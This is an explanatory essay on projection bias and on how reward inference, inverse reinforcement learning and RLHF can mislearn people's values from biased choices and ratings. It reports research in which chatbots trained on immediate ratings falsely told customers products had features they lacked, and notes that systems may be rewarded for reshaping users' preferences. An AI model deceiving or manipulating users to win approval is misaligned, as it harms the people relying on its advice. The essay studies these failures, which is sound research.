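The test is whether the buyer would choose differently if she correctly forecast her own tastes. When tastes fluctuate, she usually would. The coat buyer wants a coat that is worth its price over the whole winter, and she wouldn't buy the $110 coat if she knew how she would feel on mild days. Her tastes on cold and mild days both count, weighted by the number of days of each kind.

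The same is true of many lasting changes of taste. Someone who turns down an espresso machine because she doesn't yet like espresso wants to enjoy her coffee both before and after she acquires the taste. She would have bought the machine if she had known how much she would like espresso later. A healthy person who expects to be miserable on dialysis makes a similar error, since she and the patient both want a bearable life.

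Someone whose values will change may know everything about her later self and still stand by her choice, in which case she hasn't mispredicted anything. The writer of the directive and the patient she becomes disagree, and knowing α doesn't determine which of them should prevail. She might also foresee that her values will change but underestimate by how much. Her forecast is then wrong, but her choice is a mistake only if she would withdraw it on learning the actual size of the change.

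It can be hard for people to tell which kind of change they are going through. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which depressed people project their present feelings onto the future and the past. A depressed person may mistake a temporary mood for a settled judgement about her life. This is a reason to wait before treating a new preference as a change of values, particularly if the decision is irreversible.

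The chemotherapy survey can't separate misprediction from a conflict of values, because healthy people reported only what they would accept. Researchers could also ask them to predict what they would request as patients. Suppose 10% said they would accept the treatment, but 25% predicted they would request it if they had cancer. If 42% would actually request it, including everyone who predicted they would, misprediction would account for 17 points of the 32-point gap. The other 15 points would come from people who knew they would want the treatment but still refused it when healthy.

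## Can a learning algorithm allow for the error?

An economist who suspects projection bias can ask the buyer questions, offer her bets or wait for the weather to change. A shopping website or digital assistant mostly has records of what people did, and uses an algorithm to estimate what they want. Computer scientists call this reward inference, where "reward" is roughly what economists call utility. One form, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates reward from a person's sequence of actions.

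Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the method to revealed preference in economics and distinguish two uses for it. One is imitation, such as getting a robot to drive like a skilled driver, where the estimated values needn't be the driver's real ones as long as the robot drives well. The other is finding out what a person wants, which requires the estimated values to be correct.

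### From choices to values

Reward inference needs a set of candidate values, a model of how people choose, and a record of one person's behaviour. For each candidate, the model gives the probability that someone with those values would have acted as that person did. The algorithm then gives more weight to the candidates that make the recorded actions most likely.

The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best option. Since nobody does, researchers more often assume that people choose better options more often, and that any deviation is random noise. They call this noisy or "Boltzmann" rationality. For the coat buyer, it gives

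chance of buying = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(V − P)))

where V is what the coat is worth to her, P is the price, and λ (lambda) is how reliably she chooses. If λ is 0, she tosses a coin. If λ is very large, she almost always buys when V is above P and almost never when it is below.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the algorithm starts with three equally likely candidates for V. On ten days, five cold and five mild, it records whether she would buy the coat at $110. With projection bias, she says yes on the cold days and no on the mild ones.

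| Candidate worth | Predicted chance of a yes at $110 | Probability after ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | 12% | 1% |
| $100 (true) | 27% | 23% |
| $110 | 50% | 76% |

More data make this worse. After 100 answers in the same pattern, the algorithm calculates that $110 is more than 160,000 times as likely as the true $100. If the price had been $90, she would also have said yes half the time, and the algorithm would have settled on $90 just as firmly. The model treats the effect of the weather as noise, even though the weather explains every answer.

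If the algorithm sees her equally often at $90 and $110, it estimates $100, because the two errors cancel. They cancel only if it also sees her equally often in both kinds of weather. If four in five of the days are cold, the estimate rises to about $117.

Recording the weather doesn't solve the problem by itself. An algorithm that let the coat's worth depend on the weather on the day of purchase would estimate $120 for cold days and $80 for mild ones. Those estimates would predict her choices perfectly, but an assistant that used them to shop for her would buy the $110 coat on the first cold day, repeating her mistake.

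Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point about someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model may predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

### Building known errors into the model

The obvious remedy is a better model of how people choose. Suppose the algorithm knows that the buyer overvalues the coat by $20 on cold days and undervalues it by $20 on mild ones, and that she makes no other errors. If she agrees to pay $110 on a cold day, the coat must be worth at least $90. If she refuses to pay $110 on a mild day, it must be worth less than $130. If she also agrees to $90 on a cold day and refuses it on a mild one, the coat must be worth at least $70 and less than $110. Together, her answers narrow the range to $90–$110. Offering the coat at more prices would narrow the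 range towards $100, even if most of the days were cold.

Evans and colleagues built a model of this kind for other errors. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets and choose where to eat. They may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. They may also discount the future hyperbolically, which makes a nearby treat especially tempting. The algorithm calculates how likely the observed route would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise.

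In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and stops there instead. The algorithm infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

In another example, a person chooses doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a long detour to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. The algorithm gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A version that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

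Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. This is too close to half to show that people generally reason as the algorithm does, but it does show that many don't just count choices. Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove that the algorithm is accurate, since the judges could be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

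They don't model projection bias. The closest error they model is that of a "naive" agent, who expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now. This agent mispredicts her impatience, but her tastes stay the same. An algorithm that allowed for present bias but not projection bias could therefore overestimate what studying is worth to Anna, the student in Kaufmann's example.

Evans and colleagues write each simulated person as a short computer program, which makes it easy to add other errors. One could add the formula with α by having the simulated person plan with her predicted tastes instead of her true ones. The algorithm would also need a record of her state at each choice, but a shop's website would rarely have data on how hungry she was.

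### Errors can be informative

An error that the algorithm models correctly may even help it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of error, which did not include projection bias: random noise, an illusion of control, optimism or pessimism, a distorted sense of gains and losses, attention only to the most intense moment of an experience, two kinds of short-sightedness, and hyperbolic discounting.

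They placed these people in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible sets of values, and gave the algorithm the correct model of each person's error. For seven of the eight errors, at some strength, the algorithm inferred the person's values better than it did from perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was the distorted sense of gains and losses.

A driving simulation by Chan and colleagues shows why. A driver who plans well ahead merges into traffic in much the same way whether or not she cares about speed, so watching her reveals almost nothing about this preference. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake if she cares about speed and merges if she doesn't. The algorithm had to infer which of four possible sets of values the driver held. Its uncertainty fell by as much as if it had narrowed the four down to two when the driver had the shortest planning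 horizon, but it learned almost nothing when she had the longest.

The coat example is similar. The biased buyer would pay $40 more in cold weather than in mild weather, and an algorithm that somehow knows α can use that gap to work out how much more the coat is worth to her on a cold day than on a mild one. An unbiased buyer's purchases never reveal this difference, because she would pay $100 in any weather.

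But the benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the algorithm treat systematic errors as random noise, its inferences became much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial estimates. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small prize nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. An algorithm that treats her error as noise infers that she doesn't value the larger prize much more.

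The algorithm usually did much better than the noise model even when it assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength. It also did better when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other. This suggests that a rough value of α might be good enough, but not that a model of short-sightedness would work for someone with projection bias, which is a much larger mismatch than confusing the two kinds of short-sightedness.

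These experiments used simulated people because researchers can't check an inference about a real person without knowing her true values, and they could learn those only by making assumptions about her errors.

### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an algorithm can't work out a person's errors and her values together just from watching her.

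They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a "planner" p, which turns values into actions and includes all her biases. Her behaviour, π, is the result of applying the planner to the values:

p(R) = π

The algorithm observes π and has to find p and R. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows what the buyer would do in every situation. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce the observed behaviour. The buyer's choices are therefore compatible with her loving coats, hating them or not caring about them.

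Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- She values nothing, and her planner just produces what she does.
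- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She hates doing exactly what she does at each moment, and she always picks the worst option.

Each of these needs only a program that reproduces her behaviour, plus a few extra lines. Any pair of planner and values that explains her behaviour can be run to reproduce it, so no correct explanation can be much shorter, and the absurd ones are always among the simplest.

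We also can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite by choosing the simpler explanation. If a planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour, so do the reversed reward function and a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever it is given. Swapping one pair for the other adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that any explanation people would find sensible is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

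More observation doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of her behaviour. Her answers to questions are also behaviour, so asking her doesn't solve it either unless we assume something about how those answers relate to her values. An assistant that acts on a mistaken explanation may make choices that are very bad for her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

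This goes further than Kőszegi and Rabin's concession that an economist can always invent rational preferences to fit someone's choices. They reply that projection bias explains many results together, which is an appeal to simplicity. The theorem doesn't refute that reply. It shows that we need something other than simplicity to exclude absurd explanations, but simplicity can still help us choose among the rest.

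### Which assumptions help?

People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and think an algorithm needs some too. One example is Kőszegi and Rabin's suggestion to trust the choices a person makes about a state while she is in it.

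Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in the hand. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action fits both goals, even though they are opposites. An observer could tell which goal she had if he could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But if the evidence came from her brain activity, researchers would first have to know what each signal meant.

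Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an algorithm could learn a person's errors with only weak assumptions. One was that she plans the same way across similar tasks. Consistency isn't enough, because someone who always pursued the opposite of her values would also be consistent. They therefore also assumed either that she is close to rational or that the algorithm knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

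They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. The people were rational, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or impatient in a way that they did or didn't foresee, and each type came in a version with random noise and one without. For each type, the algorithm had 8,000 examples of behaviour. It used a neural network as the planner, then inferred the values that best explained what the person did. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the possible reward someone would get by acting perfectly on the inferred values:

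| How the algorithm got its planner | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned from 7,000 examples with known values | 89.5% |
| Started with a rational planner, then adjusted it to fit the behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learned with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. The version with no assumption linking behaviour to values inferred values that were almost useless, yet it predicted behaviour better than the others. In new grids, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the rational person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started with a rational planner. A company that judged such algorithms only by how well they predicted purchases could therefore choose the one that was worst at inferring what its customers value.

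Learning the errors did better on average than assuming a fixed model, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed rationality, the share for the rational person rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. The exact planner also did better for every biased person whose choices had no noise, even though it wrongly assumed they were rational. When choices were noisy, its share fell as low as 8.7%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, algorithms needed both learning from data and built-in knowledge of human errors. Better networks since 2019 may have reduced the accuracy lost by learning the planner, but they can't remove the need for assumptions.

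The simulations did not include projection bias, and neither of the added assumptions suits it well. An algorithm that assumes people are close to rational will favour the explanation that the coat really is worth $120 if bought on a cold day, since this makes the buyer fully rational. Examples with known values are also hard to find. We can be fairly sure that the buyer prefers $20 to $10, but choices between sums of money won't reveal her bias, because money is worth about the same to her in any weather. Her bets on her own later purchases would reveal more.

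### How accurate must the model be?

No model of human choice will be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred values. They consider choices from a continuous range, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observations and any assumed model, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true values are very far from the ones the algorithm infers.

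This construction is contrived, because the person departs from the model at precisely the actions that the algorithm happened to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a more encouraging result. It applies if, as the candidate values vary, the likelihood of each action has a single clear peak. Then

average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

where c measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. The error in the model is the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities of each action, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving it halves the largest error that the inferred values can have on average, though the actual error might not shrink at every step.

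They apply this bound to people who misunderstand the effects of their actions and to people who are short-sighted. They don't consider projection bias. In simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game, including tests with data from real players, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the values.

The result gives little reassurance about the coat buyer if the algorithm uses the noise model, because that model's error isn't small. It gives her a 50% chance of buying on a day when she is certain to buy. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model would identify the true values, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

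Skalse and Abate ask which errors in a model are harmless. They call a model robust to an error if an algorithm that uses the model still learns values equivalent to the true ones with unlimited data. Two sets of values count as equivalent if the same course of action is best under both or, on a stricter test, if both give the same ranking of all courses of action. Doubling every value, for instance, changes neither the best course of action nor the ranking.

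They prove that a model is robust only when the person's actual behaviour is what the model would predict for someone with different but equivalent values. Projection bias fails this test. On a cold day, the coat buyer acts like a rational person to whom the coat is worth $120. If an algorithm that assumes she is rational has data only from cold days, it learns a value of $120 instead of $100. At a price of $130, she shouldn't buy the coat at either value, so the mistake does no harm. At $110, the algorithm would recommend buying, although the coat is worth only $100 to her.

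### An attempt to estimate projection bias

Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, try to estimate each customer's projection bias from purchase records. They study customers who want one item, such as a computer game, and see a discounted bundle that includes a second one. A customer who doesn't currently want the second game has to judge how likely she is to want it later.

Let p be the true probability that she will want the second game. In Li and Zhao's model, she acts as if the probability of wanting it were p^a and the probability of not wanting it were (1 − p)^b. If a and b are both 1, she has no bias. If p is 0.3, a is 0.5 and b is 2, she acts as if she had a 55% chance of wanting the game and a 49% chance of not wanting it. The two needn't add up to 100%, because they are weights in her decision rather than consistent beliefs.

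Each exponent is the average of a number for the customer and a number for the item she came to buy. The model also allows for the price she expected to pay, and for people disliking a loss more than they like an equal gain. It then uses the noisy-choice formula to predict whether she takes the bundle. Li and Zhao report that the model outperforms existing methods, and that customers who overestimate the chance of wanting an item often underestimate the chance of not wanting it.

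These exponents differ from the α of Loewenstein and colleagues. Li and Zhao decided against the original formula partly because it requires the true value of a person's future preferences, which a shop may not know. But their replacement leaves out the person's present state. It can represent a customer who always overestimates how much she will play a second game, but not one who overestimates it when she is excited about games and underestimates it when she is bored with them. The exponents therefore would not distinguish a customer who is generally optimistic from one who is misled by her current enthusiasm.

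The model also estimates p from earlier purchases. If people bought those items because they mispredicted their tastes, then p, which is supposed to be the true probability, already contains some of the error. As the grid experiments showed, predicting choices well isn't evidence that an algorithm has found the right values. To test whether the exponents measure misprediction, researchers could check whether customers with a low value of a leave more of their bundled games unplayed.

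Customers and sellers could use such estimates for opposite purposes. An assistant could warn a customer that she rarely uses the extras she buys, while a shop could target bundles at customers who overestimate their later enthusiasm. Li and Zhao analyse how the bias affects the pricing of bundles, and hope their work will help sellers design them.

### People who are still learning

More recently, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an algorithm that infers a person's values by observing her as she chooses badly at first and gradually improves. In one version, her average loss compared with following the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, her behaviour approaches that of someone who chooses well apart from some random noise. They prove guarantees for some inference methods in these settings, and show that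 in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

The assumption that people's choices improve with experience fits a newcomer to a town, who soon learns how cold it gets. It fits projection bias less well, because people make the error even with a state as familiar as hunger. If the coat buyer pays $110 for a new coat every time the old one wears out, she loses $10 each time, and her average loss never shrinks. An algorithm that waited for her to improve before trusting her choices would keep overestimating what the coat is worth to her.

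## Do ratings and feedback avoid the error?

An algorithm that learns from the coat buyer's purchases can overestimate what the coat is worth to her, so a designer might ask her for ratings instead. Whether this helps depends on when she gives them. If she rates the coat in the shop, she has to predict the same 100 days of wear as when she decides whether to buy it, and on a cold day she will rate it too highly. She can avoid having to predict by waiting until after the winter and rating the coat from experience.

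Choices and early ratings can therefore contain projection bias when the value of something depends on tastes the person will have later. Late ratings don't require a forecast, although people can misjudge the past too. The timing matters for AI because developers train chatbots mostly on judgements that people make immediately.

### How language models learn from comparisons

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model so its answers get higher scores.

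The scores usually come from a version of the noisy-choice formula:

chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the two scores. If they are equal, the chance is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as a's lead grows.

A rater can immediately judge a chatbot's joke or its solution to an equation. But if the chatbot advises someone to buy a coat, the value of the advice depends on how satisfied she is with the coat after she buys it, so a rater who judges the advice immediately is making a forecast. The error may be larger if the rater is judging on behalf of a stranger, as it was when participants in the grid experiment predicted other people's choices.

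### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for raising people's expectations, even if those expectations are false. They tested this with simulated customers who wanted advice about products, restaurants or courses.

In the product setting, each customer considered three items from one of ten categories, such as televisions. Each item had a price and eight features. Only the chatbot had access to the features, so the customer had to ask about them. She then bought one item or nothing.

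Liang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, play the customer and judge which of two conversations had served her better. For each setting, they collected 11,000 comparisons and used 10,000 to train smaller models as chatbots. In one version, the customer judged the conversations before finding out whether she had bought what she wanted. In the other, which they call "hindsight simulation", she first saw a simulated outcome of her decision.

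They measured how well a customer really did as follows:

- If she bought nothing, she scored 0.
- If she bought something that didn't meet her main requirement, she scored −1.
- If it did meet the requirement, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price she paid.

For example, if suitable televisions cost $800 and $1,000 and she bought the dearer one, she scored 0.8.

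Training on immediate ratings steadily raised customers' satisfaction with the chatbot, but their true scores fell and ended below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight simulation raised both satisfaction and true scores, and the true scores ended above zero.

One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback correctly said none did. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study in which real people made better choices and were more satisfied with the hindsight-trained chatbot.

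Hindsight helps because the chatbot's claims can change what a customer expects but not what the simulation shows her afterwards, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on those claims. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate. If it wrongly shows a television breaking after a year, the chatbot still gains nothing by exaggerating how long the television will last.

### When the customer already has the facts right

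The customers in these experiments were wrong about the products. Under Liang and colleagues' definitions, a person can have false beliefs about the world, but her preferences stay fixed and she applies them correctly. The coat buyer, by contrast, knows all about the coat but mispredicts how much she will want it.

Suppose that on a cold day she rates a chatbot's advice to buy the coat for $110. Before she answers, a simulation shows her that the coat is as warm as the chatbot claimed and that half of the next 100 days are mild. She expected both. With α at 0.4, she still imagines that wearing the coat on a mild day will be worth $0.90 to her, so she values it at $120 and approves of the advice. The simulation could also show her that wearing it on a mild day will be worth only $0.50. But getting that figure right would already require information about how her tastes change, which is part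 of what the algorithm is meant to learn.

A chatbot could also win high ratings without making any false claims. If it learns from immediate ratings, it could learn to get her excited about the coat for the day, as the salesman in the earlier example did. Showing her a simulated winter a minute later may not help much, because she would still be excited. Asking her again the next day would be better.

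The experiments couldn't reveal these problems because the customers were simulated by a language model, which doesn't get cold or hungry. The results are good evidence that hindsight reduces errors about facts, but they provide little evidence on whether it reduces errors about tastes.

### Mixing ratings from cold and mild days

A reward model normally receives the request, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not whether the rater was cold, hungry or tired. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". Its examples include preferences that depend on the day of the week or the month.

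If data is unlimited and raters compare every pair of options equally often, training on comparisons provably combines the hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

Suppose people like the coat buyer compare the coat, $90 in cash and $110 in cash. They rank the coat first on cold days and last on mild days. The coat is worth $100, so it should rank second.

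| Option | Wins if half the ratings come from cold days | Wins if four in five come from cold days |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | 75% | 60% |
| The coat | 50% | 80% |
| $90 | 25% | 10% |

The errors cancel and the ranking is right when there are equal numbers of cold and mild days. Too many cold days put the coat first, and an assistant that relied on that ranking would advise people to buy the coat for $110.

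The ranking can also depend on which other options the researchers include. Suppose they add $95, $100 and $105 to the list, and four in five ratings still come from cold days. The coat again wins 80% of its comparisons. But $110 beats all four smaller sums every time and the coat one time in five, so it wins 84%. It moves ahead of the coat even though no rater has changed her mind about either option.

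Even a fair sample of days can give the wrong answer, because comparisons record which option a person prefers but not how strongly. The ski jacket seems worth $280 on one day in ten and $80 on the others. Compared with $90 and with $110, it wins only 10% of the time and so ranks below both, although it is worth $100. If people instead stated what the jacket was worth to them each day, the average would be the correct $100. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression, a standard statistical method, learns this average when people report values directly. The average is still correct only if the sample of days is fair.

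They illustrate the same problem with a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and don't want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to give less of it, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms poorer ones. The poorer and wealthier students may all be right about what they need, whereas the coat buyer's own judgments conflict from one day to the next.

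Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones. The method detected that the ratings depended on something missing from the data.

It would probably also detect the effect of the weather on ratings of the coat. But a wide range of scores doesn't show whether different people disagree, whether the same people change their minds, or who is mistaken. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that a cautious reward model, which marks down answers with uncertain scores, was less likely to prefer answers in which a user had tricked a chatbot into misbehaving. Caution would work less well for the coat, because a very cautious model would value it at about $80 and advise against buying it at $90, when it is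 worth $100.

A larger sample doesn't help when nearly all the raters are in the same state. Suppose healthy people rate a chatbot's advice to cancer patients about gruelling chemotherapy. In the survey discussed earlier, healthy people were much less willing than patients to accept such treatment. If the raters judged by what they themselves would want, they would teach the chatbot to discourage the treatment too often, however many of them there were.

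### Can people judge fairly afterwards?

People who rate a product after using it don't have to predict how much they will like it, but they can still misjudge why they liked it. Haggag, Pope and colleagues (2019) find in *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice* that people credit a product with the effect of the state they were in when they tried it, like the hungry person in Kaufmann's example who enjoys a mediocre sandwich.

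The researchers tested this with thirst, in an experiment Kareem Haggag described on *Choiceology*, a Charles Schwab podcast. They randomly assigned participants to drink either three cups of water or half a cup, then had them mix and taste a new orange drink. The thirstier group enjoyed it more. In a surprise survey a few days later, that group was also more eager to make the drink again, although their thirst at the first tasting would not affect how much they enjoyed the next one.

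Haggag and colleagues also studied thousands of visitors to an amusement park. They found that good weather on a person's last visit affected both whether she said she would return and whether she did.

It is unclear whether the article by Haggag and colleagues has been retracted. One academic listing labels it as retracted without giving a reason, but its record on EconPapers, an index of economics research, has no such label. A 2018 catalogue entry for Haggag and colleagues gives the same title a different identifier, so the label might refer to a duplicate, but this is only a guess. Until this is settled, the thirst experiment on its own is weak support for attribution bias.

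Haggag, Patterson and colleagues (2019) found similar evidence in *Attribution Bias in Major Decisions*, a study of students at the US Military Academy, which assigns class times more or less at random. Students who took a required introductory course at 7:30 a.m. were roughly 10% less likely to major in that subject than those who took it later in the day. Having another class immediately beforehand had a similar effect. The students seem to have blamed the subject for their tiredness. They might also have learned less because they were tired and then sensibly chosen another subject, but the researchers argue that explanations other than attribution bias are hard to reconcile with the full results.

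Attribution bias can therefore bring the error back even when a person rates something after using it. Suppose a drink is worth $3 to someone who is thirsty and $1 to someone who isn't. A thirsty person who says today's drink was worth $3 to her is right, but if she says a week later that it is a $3 drink, she is wrong about most occasions when she might drink it.

An algorithm can make this mistake even if she doesn't. If it records her accurate report of $3 but not her thirst, it will overestimate what the drink is worth to her on an ordinary day. The safest approach is to ask about one occasion at a time and record the person's state at the time. On the podcast, Haggag advises trying a thing again in a different state before recommending it.

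Like sales records, late ratings leave out people who decided not to buy. If a customer wrongly refuses the $90 coat on a mild day, she never wears it, so she never reviews it. Unlike real experience, a simulation can show her what would have happened if she had bought the coat.

### Learning from clicks and viewing time

Many apps and websites ask for few ratings and instead infer what people want from engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. Someone deciding whether to watch one more video has little to predict, like a customer who rents the coat by the day. Engagement records should therefore contain less projection bias than records of subscriptions or other advance purchases.

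Ratings and feedback have a different weakness. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that tries to benefit its users but observes only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they do in the moment may not be what they want overall. In the model, users can spend a long time on the platform and get little out of it. The platform can also make a series of changes that each raise engagement, until users suddenly quit.

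In their model, more engagement can leave users better or worse off, depending on how the platform changes its content. If the videos become more interesting, people may watch more and be glad they did, but if the videos only become harder to stop watching, people may regret the extra time. Viewing time may rise by the same amount in both cases, so the platform can't tell them apart from viewing time alone.

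This is closer to a self-control problem than to projection bias, because the users needn't mispredict their later tastes. But a platform can make a version of the projection error if it treats a momentary choice as a lasting preference. Suppose a grocery website records that the hungry shopper looked at pastries on Saturday and suggests them for Wednesday evening, after she has had dinner. It predicts her tastes as if α were 1. If she orders for Wednesday while still hungry on Saturday, her purchase will seem to confirm the prediction.

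Comparing purchases with later use can reveal such mistakes. Someone may subscribe to a sports channel on the night her team wins and then hardly watch it. Her subscription overstates what the channel is worth to her, and her viewing records show how often she wanted it once the excitement had passed. As in the gym study, though, she could also have been overconfident about something other than her tastes, such as how much free time she would have.

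### Systems that change people's tastes

Hunger and the weather change regardless of what an algorithm does, but an algorithm that chooses what people see or hear may also change what they like. Carroll and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which each action leads from one situation to another and earns a reward. They replace the model's fixed reward function with one that represents the person's preferences, can change over time, and can be influenced by the AI system.

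They write the reward function as R_θ, where θ (theta) represents the person's current preferences. She may judge the same event differently before and after her preferences change from θ to θ′:

R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation before the system acts, a is the action, and s′ is the situation that follows.

Suppose a music service can play a listener either a varied mix, which she rates 6 out of 10, or only dance music, which she rates 4. If it plays the mix, her tastes stay the same. If it plays dance music for a month, she gets used to it and rates it 8. By her original tastes, the service should play the mix. But if it learns from ratings at the end of the month, it will choose dance music, because 8 is higher than 6.

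This might be harmless or even good for the listener. Someone who learns to like espresso changes in the same way, and most people wouldn't call that manipulation. You can't tell from the ratings alone whether the service has broadened her tastes or only made her easier to please. That depends partly on whether we should judge by her old tastes or her new ones.

Carroll and colleagues show that existing methods for aligning AI systems with human preferences may reward the systems for influencing those preferences, even when the influence is questionable. They compare eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences change. Each definition either can permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

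Liang and colleagues use hindsight to remove the incentive to mislead people about outcomes, but they assume that people's preferences stay the same. If a system can change those preferences, late ratings may reward it for doing so. Early ratings avoid this problem, but they reward hype.

Asking the listener for permission in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either, because she may underestimate how much her tastes will change. After a month of dance music, her rating of it would rise from 4 to 8, but with α at 0.5 she expects it to rise only to 6. That is the same as her rating of the mix, so she sees no reason to agree or to object.

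### What a direct test would involve

No published study appears to have measured projection bias in the people whose ratings train AI systems. The 2025 experiments on hindsight simulation come closest, but they concern false beliefs about products. The 2026 work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues on people who learn from experience concerns choices rather than ratings.

Researchers could test this by adapting the snack experiment. They could randomly assign raters to compare two meal plans either just before or just after lunch. Both plans would be written by a chatbot for the following Wednesday evening, one light and one heavy. Hunger at the time of rating should not affect which plan suits Wednesday. If the hungry raters chose the heavy plan more often, their present state would have affected their judgement. The researchers could also ask raters how hungry they expected to be on Wednesday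 and how much they expected to enjoy each meal, to separate mispredicted tastes from mispredicted hunger and from salience.

To test whether late ratings are more accurate, the researchers could ask the raters to follow a randomly chosen plan and rate the meal that evening, then again a week later. If the two ratings differed mainly for people who had been unusually hungry at dinner, attribution bias would be a likely reason. The researchers could then train one reward model on the ratings from before lunch and another on the ratings from after lunch, and compare the resulting chatbots' advice. This would show whether the error remains after training or is too small to matter once the model has learned from thousands of other comparisons.
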